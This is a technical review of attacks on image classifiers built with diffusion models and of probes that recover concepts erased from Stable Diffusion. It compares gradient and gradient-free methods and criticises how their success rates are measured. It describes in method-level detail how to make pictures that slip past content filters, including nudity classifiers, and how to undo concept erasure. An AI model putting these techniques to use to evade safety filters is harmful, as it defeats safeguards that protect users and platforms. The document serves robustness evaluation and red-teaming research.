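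There are also stronger white-box attacks of this kind than SD-NAE. *AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports success rates near 100% against the most robust classifiers on a public leaderboard. Haque, Li and colleagues (2024) extended SD-NAE in *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* and reached a 79% success rate, though partly by adding a second stage that alters the finished picture's pixels, as an ordinary attack on a classifier does.

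### Which model failed?

If the prompt asks for a cat and the classifier labels the picture as something else, either the classifier is wrong or the generator didn't draw a cat. Only the first case is a natural adversarial example. Lin and colleagues checked by eye which had happened. EvoSeed's success rate counts every picture that the classifier labels differently from the prompt, including any in which the generator drew the wrong thing.

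Kotyan and colleagues report measures of image quality, but these assess how realistic the pictures look, not whether they match the prompt. In one of their examples, the altered noise changed the gender of the person in the picture, contrary to the prompt. The random search's pictures were badly distorted and shifted towards white, which is surprising because it kept to the same bound as EvoSeed. Many of its "successes" may therefore be failures of the generator.

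The white-box attack has the same weakness. Haque and colleagues found that SD-NAE's pictures drift away from the intended object as the number of steps increases. A wider bound or a longer search can therefore raise either attack's success rate by making the generator fail more often. Without a check by people, the table above can't show how often this happened.

An attack can also count as a success when the classifier has very little confidence in its wrong answer. In one of EvoSeed's examples, the classifier gave a picture of a volcano a 2% probability of being a parachute and a 1.75% probability of being a volcano.

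### SAGE, a gradient search for the generator's own failures

*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for the opposite kind of failure. Its method, SAGE, also lowers a classifier's confidence that the requested object is present, but it counts a success only if the object really is missing or malformed. Kotyan and colleagues criticize SAGE for breaking the link between picture and prompt, which is what it was designed to do.

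A search like this can easily go wrong, because fooling the classifier is often easier than breaking the generator. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (2025) describes the same problem, "verifier hacking", in random searches over starting noise that exploit the biases of the model scoring the pictures. Liu and colleagues addressed the problem by combining several classifiers, including one they trained only on outlines so that changes in texture and style would not fool it. In 40 test runs, adding the outline classifier raised the share of real generator failures from 32.5% to 77.5%.

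Following the gradient was also difficult. When Liu and colleagues applied ordinary PGD to the starting noise of Stable Diffusion 2.1, the classifiers' output indicated a failure in 64.3% of searches, but people confirmed only 12.5%. Three quarters of the confirmed cases used outlier noise, which the generator would be unlikely to draw by chance. Liu and colleagues attribute these poor results to vanishing gradients. To shorten the gradient's path during the search, they also mixed a small amount of the change to the noise directly into a later denoising step. They removed this shortcut before generating the final picture. When they used the full SAGE method, which includes the shortcut, people confirmed 80.7% of searches, and only 12.7% of the successful noise arrays were outliers.

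SAGE found four kinds of failure:

- **Ordinary prompts that the generator misreads.** Placing certain verbs between two animals, such as "fighting" or "chasing", made Stable Diffusion 2.1 leave one of them out of 66% to 97% of pictures. Other prompts went wrong over numbers, viewpoints, fractions or parts of objects.
- **Starting noise that gives distorted pictures whatever the prompt.** These arrays were not isolated points but formed connected regions.
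- **Starting noise that gives a natural-looking background without the object.** For a few fragile categories this was common even with random noise, at 9.2% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 50.5% from an older model, GLIDE.
- **Single token embeddings that override the prompt.** Added to almost any prompt, they made the generator draw one particular object instead.

SAGE also beat gradient-free searches over text inputs. People confirmed failures in 59.8% of its searches for ordinary prompts, compared with 6.4% for a language model that chose words greedily. For searches over an added token embedding, the rate was 87.5%, compared with 0% for random sampling. Neither gradient-free method was as capable as CMA-ES, so these results show that gradients helped but not that a good gradient-free search would have failed.

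Repairing the gradient attack on the noise made it far stronger, as it did with the masked classifiers. Kotyan and colleagues did not compare EvoSeed with a repaired version of this attack, which would have been the most direct test of their claim.

### Searching the same variable both ways

Schweiger, Cremers and Ram (2026), in *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models*, come closer to a direct comparison. They were trying to improve pictures, not to cause failures, but they ran searches with and without gradients on the starting noise of the same generators, with the same 200 prompts and the same scoring models. One of these models, ImageReward, rates how well a picture suits its prompt. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average ImageReward scores were:

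| Method | Score | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No search | −0.16 | 2.5 |
| OC-Flow, which follows gradients | 0.42 | 335 |
| Random search | 1.44 | 208 |
| CMA-ES, simplified | 1.56 | 227 |
| Their own gradient-free method | 1.62 | 227 |

The gradient method took the most time of the five and did worse than picking the best of 400 random pictures. That is strong evidence against this gradient method, but it took only 15 steps from a single starting point and could easily have got stuck near a poor starting point. As with classifiers, a gradient search that loses to random sampling has to be fixed before its results can be used to judge gradients in general. The results also call for caution about evolution strategies, because random search achieved 93% of the improvement that CMA-ES did. Most of the benefit therefore came from generating 400 pictures and keeping the best.

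### What EvoSeed requires, and newer attacks that require less

EvoSeed treats the classifier as a black box, although it needs the classifier's probabilities, not just its labels. It needs more access to the generator, because the attacker has to set each value of the starting noise. Some services let users choose a seed number, but changing it replaces the whole noise array instead of adjusting it slightly. EvoSeed therefore suits an attacker who runs an open generator and wants to fool someone else's classifier, such as a filter that screens uploaded pictures. Kotyan and colleagues show examples that passed classifiers for nudity and other inappropriate content, but give no success rates for these attacks.

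Schweiger and colleagues also found that CMA-ES took too long with more than 36,864 noise values, and a generator of 1,024 × 1,024 pictures such as SDXL-Lightning has 65,536. The covariance matrix causes the slowdown because its size grows with the square of the number of values. They kept only the matrix's diagonal, which lets each value have its own spread but ignores how values vary together. This version handled all 65,536 values and had the best ImageReward score of any method they tried on SDXL-Lightning.

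Later attacks on classifiers use fewer queries. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) convert a real photograph to a noisy latent and adjust the latent during the last five denoising steps, guided by the classifier's probabilities. They tried six query attacks this way. With at most 720 queries per image, the best reduced average accuracy across eleven classifiers from 89.4% to 12.1%, while the best transfer attack reduced it to 17.7%. Zeroth-order methods, which change all the latent's values at once, did well, but an attack that changed one value at a time left accuracy at 70.8%. Because the rival methods were transfer attacks, the results show the benefit of querying the target, but not how the method compares with attacks that use the target's weights.

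*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) searches over plain-language edits to a photograph instead of starting noise. A language model that can see the photograph proposes changes to its background, weather or materials, and an image editor makes them. The language model uses the classifier's scores to decide which kinds of edit to pursue. It also checks that the main object has survived, which helps avoid mistaking the editor's failure for the classifier's, though people would check more reliably. With at most 100 queries per image, the attack succeeded on 78% to 98% of images across eight classifiers, and successful attempts needed between 6 and 14 queries on average.

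For three of these classifiers, Song and colleagues also report results for DiffAttack, which alters a diffusion model's latents using the target classifier's gradients. DiffAttack succeeded on 89.8%, 97.6% and 88.9% of images, and the black-box attack on 89.3%, 87.2% and 90.9%. Again, the two attacks changed different things. If both sets of rates cover the same images, at least 2% of the images fooled the third classifier only under the black-box attack, and at least 10.4% fooled the second only under DiffAttack.

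## Seven erasure methods tested with gradient and gradient-free probes

All attacks on an erased model share one goal, so a tester can compare attacks that change quite different things. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, compared two gradient attacks with several tests that use no gradients. They use "probe" for any test, adversarial or not, of whether an erased model can still produce the concept. They erased 13 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. Ten were objects, such as churches and golf balls, and three were the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol.

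### The erasure methods

The denoiser takes in the prompt through its cross-attention layers, which combine the text embedding with the unfinished picture. Some of the seven methods edit only these layers, while others change more of the denoiser.

- UCE solves an equation for new cross-attention weights that map the concept's name to something else and disturb other concepts as little as possible.
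- RECE makes the same kind of edit repeatedly, each time finding embeddings that still produce the concept and removing those too.
- ESD-x retrains the cross-attention layers so that the concept's name steers the picture away from the concept.
- ESD-u has the same aim but retrains the denoiser more widely.
- STEREO searches for adversarial prompts that bring the concept back, then trains the model to resist them.
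- Task Vector trains a copy of the model to produce more of the concept, then moves the original weights θ away from the copy's weights θ′, giving θ − 1.75 · (θ′ − θ).
- Gradient ascent trains the denoiser to predict noise badly on 500 pictures of the concept, and stops after at most 60 steps to limit the damage to everything else.

Some team members had helped design ESD, UCE and Task Vector, so they had no obvious motive to make these methods look weak.

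### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues propose two ways in which erasure could work. In avoidance, the model can still draw the concept, but the concept's name no longer leads to it. In destruction, the model has become unlikely to draw the concept whatever the prompt. Bayes' rule separates the two:

P(x | c) ∝ P(x) · P(c | x)

P(x | c) is the probability that the model generates picture x from a prompt naming concept c. P(x), the unconditional likelihood, is the probability that it generates x from an empty prompt, and P(c | x) measures how well x fits the prompt. In the sampler's noise estimate, the prediction with the empty prompt reflects P(x), and the amplified difference between that prediction and the one with the real prompt reflects P(c | x). Avoidance changes this difference, while destruction changes the prediction with the empty prompt. In the published version of their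 paper, Lu and colleagues define destruction as a reduction in P(x).

It isn't always obvious from a method's stated goal which of the two it achieves. ESD aims for a model in which

P*(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)ʷ, with w > 0

so that a picture becomes less likely the better it fits c. Taken literally, this is destruction. But ESD trains the model only on prompts that name the concept. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024), which introduced the Task Vector method, suggests that ESD therefore suppresses the concept only when the prompt names it.

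Lu and colleagues also looked for a difference that doesn't depend on attacks. They gradually strengthened each edit, prompted the model with the erased concept's name, and recorded what it generated instead. Models edited with gradient ascent or Task Vector tended to settle on one replacement, usually something similar, while the two ESD models generated a variety of things. This fits the idea that the gradient ascent and Task Vector models still guide the image towards a concept they can no longer generate, and that the ESD models have lost this guidance. Lu and colleagues concede that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent replacement too.

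### Two probes that follow gradients

Textual Inversion began as a tool for users. *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022) introduced it as a way to teach a generator a new object from pictures, by learning an embedding for an invented word while the model's weights stay fixed. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) applied the idea to seven erasure methods, using it to recover the erased concept. The probe solves

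minimize over v: average of ‖n − ε(zₜ, E(v), t)‖²

Here v is the embedding of the invented word and E is the text encoder. The tester adds noise n to an example picture's latent to get zₜ, and ε is the erased model's prediction of that noise. Developers train diffusion models with the same loss, but here only v changes. Lu and colleagues used 100 example pictures and 3,000 steps.

UnlearnDiffAtk, which Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, introduced, searches over words instead. It puts three to five extra tokens in front of the original prompt and needs a target picture that shows the erased concept. Earlier attacks of this kind used a separate classifier or a second, unerased generator to guide the search. Zhang, Jia and colleagues avoided this by using the erased model itself as a classifier. For any prompt c, let e(c) be the model's average error when it predicts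 the noise in the target picture with that prompt. If all prompts are equally likely beforehand, the probability that prompt c′ belongs to the picture is

p(c′ | x) = exp(−e(c′)) / Σⱼ exp(−e(cⱼ))

The attack searches for the c′ that maximizes this probability, which in practice means lowering e(c′). Both gradient probes therefore try to reduce the noise-prediction error, but Textual Inversion can give its invented word any embedding, while UnlearnDiffAtk is limited to existing tokens.

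### Three probes that use no gradients

The inpainting and diffusion completion probes involve no search. For inpainting, Lu and colleagues took a picture of the concept from the original model, covered the centre with a white square, and had the erased model fill in the gap. For diffusion completion, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model ran the rest.

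The noise probe adds extra randomness while the picture forms. A common sampler, DDIM, estimates the clean latent at each step, then mixes in some of the predicted noise and, if the user wants, some fresh noise. Lu and colleagues multiply the fresh noise by a factor s:

zₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · ẑ₀ + √|1 − aₜ₋₁ − sσₜ²| · ε + sσₜ · n

In this formula ẑ₀ is the estimated clean latent, ε is the predicted noise, n is fresh noise and σₜ is its normal strength. The number aₜ₋₁ rises towards 1 as the picture gets cleaner. With s = 0 the sampler is deterministic, and s = 1 gives ordinary random sampling. If we treat ε and n as independent and the quantity inside the bars is positive, the total noise variance is

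(1 − aₜ₋₁ − sσₜ²) + s²σₜ² = 1 − aₜ₋₁ + s(s − 1)σₜ²

At s = 1 this is 1 − aₜ₋₁, the amount the denoiser is trained to handle at that step. At s = 1.85, the highest value tried, it exceeds that amount by about 1.57σₜ². The excess is meant to push the latent off the path that avoids the concept. Lu and colleagues repeat the process at different noise levels and use CLIP to pick the picture that best matches the concept's name. In their mathematical argument for the probe, they assume that traces of the concept survive in the model and conclude only that the chance of recovering the concept is above zero.

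| Probe | What it changes | What guides it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | One token embedding | Gradient of the noise-prediction error | Weights of the denoiser and text encoder |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Three to five tokens | Gradient of the same error | Weights of the denoiser and text encoder |
| Inpainting | The covered part of a picture | Nothing | A way to submit a picture and a mask |
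| Diffusion completion | The latent after 5 or 10 steps | Nothing | Control of the sampler, and the unerased model |
| Noise probe | The noise added at every step | CLIP's choice among finished pictures | Control of the sampler |

Only inpainting could be a black-box test of an ordinary service, and only if the service lets users edit pictures.

### The detection rates

The table gives the percentage of pictures, across the ten objects, in which an image classifier recognized the erased object. The classifier recognized the object in about 78% of the unerased model's pictures, so a rate of 78% means full recovery. The last column shows how often the classifier recognized other concepts that the erasure should have left alone.

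| Erasure method | Plain prompt | Textual Inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Noise probe | Completion, 5 steps | Completion, 10 steps | Inpainting | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 69.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 68.5 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 68.2 | 71.7 |
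| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 66.8 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 63.8 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 61.7 | 52.2 |

Inpainting has the highest rates in most rows, but for a reason that has little to do with the erased models, as explained below. Of the other probes, Textual Inversion has the highest average across the seven methods (34%), slightly ahead of completion after 10 steps (33%) and far ahead of the noise probe (15%) and UnlearnDiffAtk (13%). On UCE, it recovered the object almost as often as the unerased model drew it. If the rates describe the same cases, Textual Inversion found failures that the noise probe missed in at least 49% of the UCE cases.

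The two gradient probes also gave different results. On RECE, Textual Inversion scored 58.2% and UnlearnDiffAtk 7.2%, although both used the model's weights and followed the gradient of the same error. RECE resisted UnlearnDiffAtk better than Task Vector did but resisted Textual Inversion worse, so a tester who ran only one probe would rank the two methods according to which probe they chose. Lu and colleagues call it surprising that RECE reproduced erased concepts in the completion test, but Textual Inversion had already exposed the same weakness. Textual Inversion can use any embedding, not just those of existing words, which probably explains much of the gap between the two probes. In an earlier version of the work, *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, Lu and colleagues attribute Textual Inversion's strength to this freedom, its example pictures and its access to the weights.

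The noise probe had a higher success rate than UnlearnDiffAtk on four of the seven methods, but it beat both gradient probes only on Task Vector. Its lead there, 11.0% to 10.3%, is smaller than the standard deviation of 2.1 points that Lu and colleagues report for UnlearnDiffAtk. The rates also don't show that the noise probe succeeded in any case where both gradient probes failed. Together, the gradient probes could have succeeded in up to 6.2 + 10.3 = 16.5% of cases, which could include every case where the noise probe succeeded.

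Lu and colleagues show pictures of churches that the noise probe recovered where both gradient probes had failed, using the same prompt and starting noise. They don't count these cases or run the gradient probes on them a second time.

STEREO provides better evidence, because completion after 10 steps recovered the object in 21.2% of cases, while the two gradient probes together succeeded in at most 10.0% (6.3% + 3.7%). So in at least 11.2% of cases, completion worked and both gradient probes failed. This calculation assumes that all the probes used the same cases, which is only roughly true because Lu and colleagues ran UnlearnDiffAtk on fewer prompts than the other probes to save computation.

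This result is plausible because STEREO is trained to resist adversarial prompts, and a partly finished picture doesn't reach the denoiser through the prompt. The original model has already drawn part of the object in that picture. That alone doesn't explain the 21.2%, since the model edited with gradient ascent completed the object in only 3.2% of cases from the same kind of start. STEREO's rate after 5 steps was also only 3.2%, so its failure appears only once the original model has done a fifth of the denoising.

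Low rates can also mean that the erasure damaged the whole model, since a model whose pictures are all less recognizable will score lower on every probe. After STEREO or gradient ascent, the classifier recognized other concepts in only about 52% of pictures, compared with 70% to 75% after UCE, RECE or either version of ESD. Dividing by the rate for other concepts roughly corrects for this. STEREO's 21.2% becomes 40%, and Task Vector's 11.0% becomes 18%. Gradient ascent still looks robust, with a highest rate of 6.5%, or about 12% after the correction.

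### Keeping the best of several pictures

The noise probe generates several pictures for each prompt and keeps one, so part of its success may come from repetition, as with the repeated requests to Llama 2. If each independent try has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 30% in seven tries (1 − 0.95⁷) and 71% in 24.

It is unclear how many tries the noise probe had. Lu and colleagues mention seven noise levels in the main text, but their appendix lists six, each combined with four scaling factors, for 24 pictures per prompt. In the earlier version, they ran the probe five times over a much wider range of noise levels, yet the CLIP scores for the five erasure methods covered in both versions match to one decimal place. The next table shows what repeating the plain prompt would achieve with each number of tries, if the tries were independent, every case had the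 same chance of success, and CLIP always picked a successful picture when there was one.

| Erasure method | Plain prompt, once | 5 tries | 7 tries | 24 tries | Noise probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 20% | 27% | 66% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 17% | 23% | 59% | 30.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 5% | 7% | 21% | 27.7% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 18% | 25% | 62% | 13.0% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 11% | 14% | 41% | 11.0% |
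| STEREO | 0.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 3% | 4% | 13% | 2.7% |

These predictions are upper limits because the chance of success varies between cases. Suppose all of Task Vector's plain-prompt successes came from one of the ten objects, which appeared 22% of the time. Then 24 tries would almost always recover that object and never the other nine, for a total of about 10% instead of the predicted 41%. Results could also be lower than predicted because CLIP may choose a picture in which the classifier doesn't recognize the object.

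Even so, repetition could fully explain the 11.0% on Task Vector, the one result in which the noise probe beat both gradient probes. Five tries with the plain prompt could reach that rate, and so could 24 tries if the cases varied greatly in difficulty. The 27.7% on ESD-u is harder to explain this way, because it is above the limit even for 24 tries. But that limit depends on a plain-prompt rate of only 1.0%, for which Lu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.7 points. A true rate of 1.7% would raise the limit to 34%.

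The description of UnlearnDiffAtk includes 40 samples per experiment but doesn't specify whether a single success among them counted as a successful attack, so repeated sampling may have helped this gradient probe too.

### Ordinary randomness

Lu and colleagues also ran the plain prompt with two standard random samplers, without the excess noise. They report this for three erasure methods:

| Sampling | ESD-u | ESD-x | UCE |
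|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt in the main results | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| DDPM, a standard random sampler | 13.0% | 20.4% | 16.9% |
| DDIM with s = 1 | 13.8% | 20.6% | 18.3% |
| Noise probe | 27.7% | 30.7% | 21.9% |

Ordinary random sampling accounts for more than half of the gain over the plain prompt for ESD-x and UCE, and just under half for ESD-u. A user who runs one of these models with a standard random sampler may therefore see the erased object in 13% to 21% of pictures without attacking the model. Comparing an attack on such a model with a baseline of 1% to 4% makes the attack look more effective than it is.

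The extra noise may still help, especially on ESD-u, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Lu and colleagues don't say whether the ordinary samplers also had several tries with CLIP choosing the best picture. A proper control would give an ordinary sampler the same number of tries and use CLIP to choose in the same way. One of the noise probe's 24 settings, with s = 1 and no further scaling, is ordinary random sampling.

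The CLIP scores in this comparison are inconclusive. The noise probe's printed scores (27.99, 30.56 and 30.65) are identical to those for Textual Inversion in the earlier version of the paper, so they are probably a copying error. The main results give 27.7, 28.0 and 27.8, only one to two points above the ordinary samplers. The probe also used CLIP to select its pictures, and keeping the highest-scoring picture from several raises the average even if the extra noise has no effect.

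### What inpainting leaves in view

The white square in the inpainting probe is 225 × 225 pixels in a 512 × 512 picture, so it covers 19% of the area. The classifier also receives the other 81%, which the unerased model drew. It might therefore still recognize a church from its tower and walls even if an erased model filled the square with nonsense.

The detection rates suggest that this happened often. All seven methods scored between 61.7% and 69.1%, compared with 77.7% for the unerased model. Gradient ascent and STEREO scored 61.7% and 63.8%, although Lu and colleagues say that both produced little or no meaningful inpainting. The surroundings alone may therefore be enough to produce a detection rate of roughly 60%. Lu and colleagues could have measured this by classifying the pictures with the square left blank.

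They also computed CLIP scores for the covered area alone, which avoids the problem. The unerased model scored 29.5, UCE and ESD-x about 27, Task Vector 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. These scores only partly support the distinction between avoidance and destruction, because ESD-u, which Lu and colleagues class as avoidance, filled the gap less faithfully than Task Vector and gradient ascent, the two methods they describe as closest to destruction. Most of these differences are small relative to the standard deviations of around 3 points.

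After Task Vector erased Van Gogh's style from a model, the model still completed a recognizable *Starry Night*, even though Task Vector did well against Textual Inversion. Much of the painting was visible around the square being filled in, so the model may have continued the surrounding brushwork without being able to produce the style unaided.

### Guiding the picture with a separate classifier

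The published version of the study adds a probe guided by a separate classifier. Lu and colleagues train this small classifier to recognize the concept in noisy latents. At every denoising step, they use the classifier's gradient to move the latent slightly in the direction that makes the classifier more confident. The tester therefore needs the same control of the sampler as for the noise probe, but doesn't need gradients from the erased model.

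Papernotes' machine-written summary of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* gives detection rates for this probe combined with extra noise: 75.6% for UCE, 73.3% for ESD-x, 36.7% for RECE, 35.1% for Task Vector, 20.3% for STEREO and 4.1% for gradient ascent. These figures are less certain than those in the tables above, though the summary repeats the older rates correctly. If the new figures are right, Textual Inversion is no longer the strongest probe on UCE or ESD-x, but it remains well ahead on RECE.

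The Task Vector figure would matter most. It is more than twice the 16.5% that Textual Inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk could have reached together at most, so both would have missed failures in at least 18.6% of cases. Repeated attempts may have inflated this rate too, because the summary mentions a search over 24 guidance strengths. But the rate would be hard to explain by repeating the plain prompt alone, since the noise probe also had several tries and reached only 11.0%.

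With the new probe included, Lu and colleagues conclude that most erasure methods rely on avoidance. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) supports this with a different test. Six erasure methods, including UCE and ESD, were used to edit models, and small changes to the edited models' weights often brought the concept back. Changing the weights creates a new model, so this test shows what the erasure left behind but not which inputs would expose it.

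Developers have since adopted the distinction, but not always the wider set of probes. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding that early methods hide concepts instead of destroying them, and describes the completion and inpainting probes. It names STEREO as the state of the art in resisting attacks, and tests robustness with UnlearnDiffAtk and a version of Textual Inversion. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, these two kinds of attack missed at least half of the STEREO failures that completion exposed.

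## The same attack with and without the model's weights

Most of the comparisons so far changed the attack as well as the attacker's access. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) kept the attack the same and changed only the model used to prepare it. In one version, the attacker has the erased model's weights. In the other, the attacker prepares the input on the original model and then tries it on the erased one.

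### The benchmark

The targets are ten everyday classes, including airplanes, cats and trucks, erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by three methods. Lu and colleagues also studied two of these methods, ESD and UCE. The third, Receler, trains against attacks. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it inserts small trainable modules after the denoiser's cross-attention layers, trains them with adversarial prompts, and limits their effect to the part of the picture that shows the concept.

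Weng and colleagues generated 150 pictures per class, using five prompt templates with 30 random seeds each, and each average below covers 1,500 pictures. The concept reproduction rate is the share of pictures in which an object detector finds the class. The unedited model scored 96.1% on plain prompts, so an attack can hardly do better than that. Adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell raised ESD's rate from 26.5% to 66.7% and UCE's from 18.5% to 36.9%, but left Receler's at about 15%.

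Weng and colleagues use "black-box" for the version of the attack that doesn't use the erased model's weights. This version is a transfer attack with an almost ideal surrogate, because the erased model is an edited copy of the surrogate. The attacker also has to feed an embedding or a starting noise into the erased model, so "without the erased weights" describes the attack more accurately than "black-box" does.

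### Learned embeddings

The first attack is Textual Inversion. Weng and colleagues learned an embedding for an invented word from each reference picture in 1,500 gradient steps, put the word into the prompt templates and generated pictures from fresh random noise. These are the average reproduction rates:

| Input to the erased model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
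| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Embedding learned on the unedited model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| The same, from slightly perturbed pictures | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |

Using the erased model's weights raised the rate by 44 to 55 points. A likely reason is that the search on the erased model follows gradients that already reflect the edit, so it moves towards embeddings that the edit missed. On the unedited model, the ordinary word for the class still works, so nothing steers the search away from embeddings close to that word, which are the ones that erasure is most likely to have blocked. Some transferred embeddings did worse than no attack. UCE's model drew airplanes in 36.0% of pictures when the prompt named them, but in only 7.3% with a transferred embedding.

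In the perturbed version, the attacker adds a random amount, up to 8 brightness levels, to every pixel of the reference picture before learning the embedding. Weng and colleagues suggest that this makes the embedding's meaning drift. A small drift could move the embedding out of the blocked region while it still represents the class, but a larger one could move it so far that it no longer does. The results for single classes fit this explanation. Against UCE, perturbation raised the rate for birds from 8.0% to 54.7% but lowered the rate for ships from 70.0% to 59.3%. Measuring how far the embeddings moved, and whether they still worked on the unedited model, would test the explanation.

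Perturbation did not make up for lacking the model's weights. In all 30 combinations of class and erasure method, the embeddings learned on the erased model did at least as well as both transferred versions.

### Running the sampler backwards

The second attack computes a starting noise from a picture of the erased class. It uses DDIM inversion, which runs the deterministic DDIM sampler backwards. From the picture's clean latent, each step computes a slightly noisier one:

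zₜ₊₁ = √(aₜ₊₁/aₜ) · [zₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε(zₜ, c, t)] + √(1 − aₜ₊₁) · ε(zₜ, c, t)

As before, ε is the denoiser's noise prediction for prompt c, and aₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The first term removes the predicted noise and rescales the result. The second adds the same prediction back at the strength of the next noise level. An exact reversal would need the prediction at zₜ₊₁, which the attacker doesn't have yet, so the formula uses the one at zₜ. *TINA*, which also attacks through the starting noise, corrects the resulting errors by optimizing each latent with gradients. Plain DDIM inversion uses only forward passes through the denoiser, so even the version that uses the erased weights is gradient-free.

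Weng and colleagues then let the erased model generate a picture from the computed noise. The attack worked best with an empty prompt:

| Model used to compute the noise | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| The erased model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 89.9% | 78.1% | 90.5% |

An empty prompt probably works best because it keeps the path from noise back to the image close to the path from the image to noise. *TF-ICON* (2023), a method for combining images, avoids informative prompts during inversion on the grounds that any information in the prompt can make the two paths diverge. An empty prompt also leaves the sampler no prompt effect to exaggerate.

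### Why UCE shows almost no gap

For UCE, the rates with and without the erased model's weights differed by no more than chance would explain, and by less than 1.5 points in each of the ten classes. Because UCE limits the effect of its edit on other prompts, the edited and unedited denoisers should make nearly the same predictions with an empty prompt and turn a picture into nearly the same noise. An attacker could then use the original model in place of the target when the prompt is empty.

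If this is right, the gap should return when the prompt names the erased class, because the edit then changes the predictions. The gap did return, with a rate of 91.2% with the erased model's weights and 34.7% without them. ESD and Receler change the model by training, which can also alter its predictions for an empty prompt. That would explain why their rates fell when the attacker used the unedited model.

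The results with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the target, only partly fit this account. A less similar surrogate should do worse, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 did worse only against UCE. Against ESD and Receler, it did much better than the model from which they were made. Weng and colleagues suggest that the mismatch produces noise outside the region where the erased model learned to suppress the class. They also write that the mismatched surrogate gave consistently higher rates, but their result for UCE contradicts this. For each of the three models, an attacker who tried both surrogates and kept the better one would have come within about 4 points of the attacker with the weights.

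### Does the noise already contain the picture?

The high rates for latent inversion may not show that the erased models retain knowledge of the classes. The attacker starts with a picture of an airplane, converts it to noise and converts the noise back. If the noise stores the picture, an airplane will appear even if the model can't generate one on its own. The noise is large enough to store the picture, since it has as many values as the latent it must reproduce (4 × 64 × 64, or 16,384).

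The problem is clear in the extreme case of a denoiser that has learned nothing and always predicts zero noise. Each inversion step multiplies the latent by √(aₜ₊₁/aₜ), and the matching sampling step divides it by the same factor. The output is an exact copy of the original picture, and the "noise" in between is a faint version of that picture.

Real inverted noise also keeps traces of its source. In one example from *Training-Free Sketch-Guided Diffusion with Latent Optimization* (2024), noise computed from a sketch produced a sketch-like picture even though the prompt asked for a photo.

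With the erased weights and an empty prompt, the attack rates for the three models were within about 2 points of each other and close to the 96.1% ceiling. With learned embeddings, the rate for Receler was clearly different from the other two. The similar rates with the empty prompt look suspicious because copying would produce them, but three equally superficial erasures would too.

### Controls that could tell copying from knowledge

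The most direct control is to run the same attack on a model that never learned the class, ideally one trained the same way but without pictures of it. If this model also returns airplanes in about 93% of cases, the attack's success is not evidence of what the erased models retain. If it returns far fewer, the difference measures what remains after erasure.

The extended version of *TINA*, published in August 2026, includes a crude control of this kind, a denoiser with random weights. DDIM inversion with an empty prompt produced recognizable, target-like pictures even from that denoiser. The original attack had no such check, and the result makes a recovered picture alone weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than it had seemed.

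The new version, TINA+, tries to exclude copying by monitoring the energy of the latent, which is the sum of its squared values. If z₀ is the clean latent and D its number of values, ordinary noising gives an expected energy of

aₜ · ‖z₀‖² + (1 − aₜ) · D

The denoiser that always predicts zero would produce only the first term. By the last steps, its latent's energy would be about 90 standard deviations below the expected value. The random network's energy collapsed similarly. TINA+ penalizes paths whose energy falls too low and skips the first part of the inversion by adding ordinary random noise to the picture. It still recovered erased concepts from models edited by twelve methods, while its constraints suppressed the false recoveries from the random network.

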